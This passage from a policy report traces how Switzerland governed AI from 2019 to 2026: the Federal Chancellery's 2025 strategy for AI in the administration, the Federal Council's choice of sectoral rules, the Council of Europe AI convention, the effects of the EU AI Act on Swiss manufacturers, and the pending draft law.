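After ChatGPT and similar tools became widely available, the departments' general secretaries asked for answers to 16 questions about AI in the administration. They then commissioned a strategy from the Bundeskanzlei (Federal Chancellery), the government's central staff office. The Chancellery published the *Strategie Einsatz von KI-Systemen in der Bundesverwaltung* in March 2025. The strategy covers all AI systems in the administration. Its five principles are that AI use should be human-centred and trustworthy, integrated across offices, clear about responsibilities, sustainable, and reliable.

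These principles overlap heavily with the 2020 guidelines, but the aims have shifted towards efficiency. Under the strategy, offices should concentrate on saving time and money until 2030. It also aims to establish the legal, technical and organisational basis for partly or fully automating certain steps, such as first-instance rulings. In 2019, the officials had wanted a human to keep the final say in such matters for the time being. The Chancellery did not say that this should change yet, but it began preparing for the change.

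The administration prioritized 12 of 28 possible goals. These did not include a comprehensive overview of the AI systems in use or planned, although the Chancellery expected the public to learn through the strategy which systems the administration uses.

The Chancellery's *Umsetzungsplan KI-Teilstrategie*, the implementation plan, has eight measures:

1. stronger coordination through CNAI;
2. training for staff;
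3. an internal marketplace for reusable AI components;
4. a handbook on using AI;
5. concrete requirements based on general AI principles;
6. a generative AI system for the whole administration;
7. a report on the legal framework for automation;
8. a survey of where AI could improve efficiency.

The fifth measure addresses the main weakness of the 2020 guidelines. The Bundeskanzlei and two security offices are to turn principles such as human oversight into specific requirements and recommendations for designing, managing and operating AI systems. They would build these into procedures that offices already use, such as the federal project management method. Officials would then consider who checks a system's output as part of planning a project, without having to look up separate guidelines.

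On 12 December 2025, the Federal Council took note of the plan and amended the Digitalisation Ordinance to move CNAI's contact point to the Chancellery on 1 February 2026. It put off the decision on funding until spring 2026, according to its press release, *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025). A separate *Konzept zur Weiterentwicklung der Koordination für den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz* provided for a stronger network without new committees.

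In September 2026, Swiss IT Magazine's *Bundesverwaltung streicht wegen knapper Mittel zwei von sechs KI-Massnahmen* reported that the federal administration had cut its AI measures from eight to six because only two million francs were available. The Chancellery intends to carry out the remaining six between 2026 and 2028, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesverwaltung kündigt neue Priorisierung ihrer KI-Projekte an* (2026). Hediger reported in *Bundesverwaltung priorisiert KI-Strategiemassnahmen* that the strategy itself continues.

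The government's plans for automation still kept growing. In October 2026, it published a report that grouped more than 130 administrative processes into ten types, including the examination of applications and cases. The government saw potential for greater efficiency in all ten, but the legal framework for automation tools was still being prepared, according to Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026). Later that month, Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported plans to take stock of where authorities use AI and where the risks lie. These plans suggest that CNAI's project list had not given the government a complete picture.

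### Whether the guidelines still apply

The guidelines appear to remain in force. The OECD database entry *Guidelines on AI*, last updated on 25 December 2025, lists them as active, and there is no sign that the Federal Council has repealed or replaced them. A subheading in Inside IT's *Bund beschleunigt Verwaltungsprozesse mit KI* (2026) refers to newly adopted AI guidelines, but the article describes the October report on automation and does not mention that the 2020 guidelines were replaced.

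The practical importance of the 2020 guidelines is harder to establish. The 2025 strategy's passage on which standards offices should follow lists legal requirements, international norms, industry standards and a federal code of conduct for data science and AI. The fifth measure of the implementation plan draws on the strategy, the same code and international agreements. Neither passage mentions the guidelines. An official starting an AI project in December 2026 would therefore probably begin with the Chancellery's documents, even though the Federal Council's guidelines still formally apply.

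## How the case against a general AI law fared from 2021 to 2026

In 2019 and 2020 the Federal Council took note of the officials' finding that existing law was suitable in principle, adopted guidelines for its own administration and left new rules to the offices responsible for each field. The European Commission did not propose its AI Act, which would set rules for AI across all sectors, until 21 April 2021. Switzerland therefore judged that it needed no such law when it had neither a draft of its own nor a worked-out foreign example to consider.

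### The two follow-up studies

In December 2019 the Federal Council also ordered studies of international AI rules and of the influence of online intermediaries on public opinion, two matters the working group had left open.

The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) was due to finish the first study by the end of 2020, but the Federal Council did not take note of it until 13 April 2022, more than 15 months later. In *Artificial intelligence and international rules* (2022), the department's lawyers described global AI rules emerging on five levels: treaties; non-binding agreements; national laws with effects abroad; technical standards and companies' own rules; and de facto rules that form as technology spreads. Most of the debates were at an early stage, but they shared the assumptions that governments needed to regulate AI, that regulation should be based on principles and risk,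 and that public and private users should follow some of the same principles.

The lawyers acknowledged that some of this differed from the Swiss discussion. They wrote that Switzerland could still legislate in its own way, but that large differences from international rules would harm its access to global markets and supply chains. This was a new kind of objection to the 2019 finding because it would hold even if Swiss law protected people adequately.

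The FDFA proposed a group of legal experts on AI within the administration, better coordination of Swiss positions abroad and closer work with standards organisations. Its fourth proposal, the most important for legislation, was for the Federal Council to give a Swiss delegation a mandate by the end of 2022 to negotiate an AI treaty in the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation separate from the EU. Switzerland later chaired those negotiations.

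The study of intermediaries was due in spring 2021. Its direct influence on later legislation is hard to trace, but the government did take up its subject in a planned law on platforms. According to OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), the office examined how AI affects users of platforms such as Google and YouTube, and the law is meant partly to limit the harmful effects of recommendation algorithms. On 29 October 2025, the government opened a consultation on the law, which would require very large platforms and search engines to be fairer and more transparent (Swiss Federal Council, *New law on communication platforms and search engines*, 2025).

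Of the responses, 136 were favourable and 53 unfavourable. Twenty-two cantons welcomed the draft, while the parties SVP, FDP and EDU opposed it, along with Google and Meta. These figures come from Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023, updated October 2026). The Federal Council then decided to state expressly that the law covers AI search engines, and to make the largest services assess and reduce risks to minors. It plans to send the bill to Parliament in summer 2027.

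The platform bill is good evidence that Switzerland can place binding duties on private companies without a general AI law, but also that this process is slow. Parliament will receive the bill about six years after the study was due. In the meantime, AI search engines, which officials did not have to consider in 2019, have come onto the market.

### Pressure from the EU, Strasbourg and Parliament

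The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and places strict duties on high-risk systems before they reach the market. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems have none. General-purpose models have separate rules.

The Act does not bind Switzerland, but it applies to Swiss companies that put AI systems on the EU market, and to systems run from Switzerland if people in the EU use the results. A Zurich firm that uses software to rate job applicants for a German employer would therefore very probably fall under it, even if it sold no software in Germany.

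For manufacturers, the larger problem concerns the Swiss-EU agreement on mutual recognition, which lets a Swiss testing body certify a product for both markets. The agreement covers about two thirds of the trade in industrial products between Switzerland and the EU, and the AI Act affects 12 of its 20 product sectors if the products contain AI. One example is a lift that has an AI safety component and already needs an outside assessment. Under the timetable as of autumn 2024, its Swiss maker would need a second assessment by a body in the EU, and an authorised representative there, from August 2027.

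Swiss makers of medical devices had already lost mutual recognition, even though Switzerland had adopted rules matching the EU's 2017 regulation on these devices, which came into force in May 2021. The EU refused to update the agreement because talks on institutional questions had stalled. OFCOM expected that an update covering AI would be possible in 2028 at the earliest, once a wider package of agreements with the EU was in force. Copying the AI Act alone would therefore not have removed the barrier. This weakens the trade argument for a Swiss version of the Act, at least in the short term, but not the argument for adapting the rules on those 12 kinds of product.

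The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention on 17 May 2024, after negotiations among 57 countries. It was the first legally binding intergovernmental agreement on AI. States that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, give people legal remedies and have a way to assess risks. The provisions apply directly to public authorities. For private companies, each state must address the risks in keeping with the treaty's purpose and declare how it will do so. The convention does not list banned applications, and it excludes national defence and most research and development. A state can therefore implement it without passing a general AI law.

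Domestic pressure grew after ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. In 2023 Marcel Dobler, a member of Parliament, submitted a postulate (a request that the government examine a question) asking for clarity about AI's legal situation. The following year, a coalition organised by AlgorithmWatch called on the Federal Council to act against discrimination by AI. By then, nearly every party in Parliament was taking a strong interest in AI, according to *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), a survey by OFCOM (BAKOM in German).

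### The review of 2023 to 2025

On 22 November 2023, the Federal Council told OFCOM and the FDFA's Europe Division to prepare an overview of regulatory approaches by the end of 2024. They were to start from existing Swiss law and look for approaches compatible with both the AI Act and the convention, with no outcome set in advance. About 25 federal agencies took part, and the overview appeared on 12 February 2025 with three supporting analyses.

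The Federal Office of Justice wrote the legal analysis, and it used a more demanding test than the working group had. In 2019, officials had asked whether Swiss law could deal with the problems they knew of. The Office of Justice compared Swiss law with the convention provision by provision, and sorted the results into three groups:

- **Sufficient:** protection of democratic processes and the rule of law, and public consultation on important AI questions.
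- **Present but too weak:** transparency and oversight, safe innovation, legal remedies and procedural safeguards.
- **Missing:** a framework for managing the risks and impacts of AI systems, and an effective mechanism for overseeing compliance with the convention.

TA-SWISS had already described the weakness on transparency in 2020. The lack of a risk framework was a newer point. The impact assessments under the revised Data Protection Act cover only part of what an AI system can do to people.

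These gaps are measured against a treaty, so they do not prove that the working group misjudged the law of 2019. In the traditional fields, the Office of Justice largely confirmed the group's work. It found that liability law was flexible enough for courts to reach fair results, that strict liability and compulsory insurance covered self-driving cars and drones, and that criminal and patent law needed no general reform. However, it saw a need to modernise the Product Liability Act and to legislate on some aspects of employment, such as software that influences hiring.

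Copyright had become more urgent too. The Office of Justice left open whether training an AI system on protected works is relevant under copyright law. If it is, lawmakers have to consider how developers can train systems lawfully, and if it isn't, they have to consider another way to protect the interests of authors and publishers.

Parliament moved faster than the administration on AI and media copyright. In a 2023 consultation on a right to payment for media companies, most participants opposed covering AI in the same bill. Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025, with later updates) and SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss parliament considers adding AI apps to media copyright bill* (2026) report that both chambers later sent the bill back because it did not cover AI. The Federal Council now has to examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payment for journalism.

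For the sectoral analysis, OFCOM asked 66 federal bodies about their plans for regulating AI, and 41 replied. Eighty percent of respondents thought a purely sectoral approach was not enough. They doubted that separate revisions could produce suitable rules for every sector in time, and feared that the rules would diverge. They also thought it more efficient to pool staff and expertise, though sector-specific questions would still go to the sectors.

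This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the 2019 position, because sectoral regulation depends on these same offices. The working group had relied on offices' judgments of their own fields when it concluded that little was missing. Still, 25 bodies did not answer, each respondent used its own definition of AI, and a body could support some common rules without supporting a Swiss AI Act. BAKOM concluded that technology-neutral law had left the sectors well placed, but that action was needed at particular points.

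The 20 countries in OFCOM's country analysis did not favour a single form of regulation. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred sectoral rules, while Brazil, Canada and South Korea were working on horizontal ones. Few outside the EU had binding AI-specific rules in autumn 2024. Most had a national AI strategy or action plan, which Switzerland still lacked, and all 20 recognised a need for action.

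The overview also gives the results of the second survey on the 2020 guidelines, which OFCOM carried out in spring 2024, although its web page still described the survey as planned. Just over a third of respondents wanted changes, mainly more detail, and OFCOM recommended considering a revision.

OFCOM then set out three options, each going further than the one before:

1. Continue with sectoral changes only, without ratifying the convention.
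2. Ratify the convention, either with minimum implementation, where the state has more extensive duties than companies, or with similar duties for both.
3. Ratify the convention and also adopt rules in line with the EU's AI Act, including its risk categories.

### The decision of February 2025

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to bring the convention into Swiss law. According to OFCOM's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, amendments to the law should be sector-specific as far as possible, with general rules only in central areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures, such as industry solutions, are to supplement the legislation. This approach is closest to the minimum version of the second option.

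OFCOM had judged the options by whether they would strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights (including economic freedom) and increase public trust. The first option would have left the country outside a treaty whose negotiations it had chaired. The third might have eased exports, but it would have brought heavy regulation, and many companies feared the bureaucracy. The second let the government address rights while leaving it mostly free to choose how.

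The business federation economiesuisse had already rejected a law on the EU model. Its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* called the decision far-sighted and argued that existing laws could already answer many questions about AI. Gabriel Meier, quoted by SWI swissinfo.ch, agreed that ratification would keep Switzerland from being sidelined on trustworthiness, but he wanted cross-sectoral rules closely aligned with the AI Act and objected to amending a patchwork of sector laws. They disagreed about how to carry out the convention, a question the Federal Council had mostly postponed.

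The decision changed some parts of the 2019 position much more than others:

| Question | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology neutrality | Preferred, with exceptions | Still preferred, with exceptions |
| Sectoral rules | Adapt the law for the specific application | Sectoral where possible, general rules in central areas of fundamental rights |
| New legislation | No fundamental changes needed | Amendments needed to carry out the convention |
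| Private companies | Free to use AI under existing law; new intervention needs a special justification | Binding measures in some areas, plus voluntary commitments; extent still open |

Technology neutrality remained a principle, but it will be harder to apply because the convention deals specifically with AI systems, and OFCOM adopted the convention's definition of them. Whoever drafts the Swiss bill must either single out AI or find neutral wording that gives the same protection.

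The change for private companies could be large or small. The Office of Justice concluded that self-regulation without government measures would probably not satisfy the convention, but that the convention covers dealings between private parties only where fundamental rights have a direct or indirect effect on them. In the earlier example of the reliable payer refused a loan because of their district, the applicant has no special right to learn that software produced the score if a loan officer makes the final decision. The new law could give them that right, but the convention's wording is too general to guarantee it.

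### Signed, but without a draft law

Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a publication of Bern University of Applied Sciences. Signing expresses an intention to join, but a state becomes bound only when it ratifies. *Schweizer KI-Regulierung nimmt Form an*, an article by the law firm Wenger Vieli, described ratification as outstanding in April 2025. Switzerland has almost certainly still not ratified as of December 2026, because the government has yet to publish the amendments it needs to carry out the treaty.

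The justice department was due to have a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026. The Swiss Federal Chancellery listed its main subjects as transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. On 28 October 2026, however, the Federal Council took note of an interim report, and the consultation is now planned for spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. The draft has not appeared, so its exact duties remain unknown. The government has confirmed only that there will be general rules on matters such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination, and that other amendments will be as sector-specific as possible.

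The voluntary part is further along. In October OFCOM published a new overview of sectoral measures and a toolkit to help associations and companies write their own AI codes. Swiss media groups already have such a code. According to Digital Watch's *Swiss media groups launch responsible AI journalism framework*, media companies handle complaints first, and an independent ombudsperson takes serious or unresolved cases and publishes an annual report. This gives readers somewhere to complain, which the 2020 guidelines never gave people affected by federal AI systems. But it is a voluntary commitment by one industry and does not replace the missing statute.

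Parliament has begun to ask about dangers that the 2019 report barely considered. Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and Rösti wants global governance of AI to be "minimal" (SWI swissinfo.ch, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). By October 2026, members of all political groups in the National Council, Parliament's larger chamber, were demanding that the summit focus on global AI risks (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). In November, the Federal Council opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the motion's aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). A motion can oblige the government to act if both chambers pass it, so the final decision rests with Parliament.
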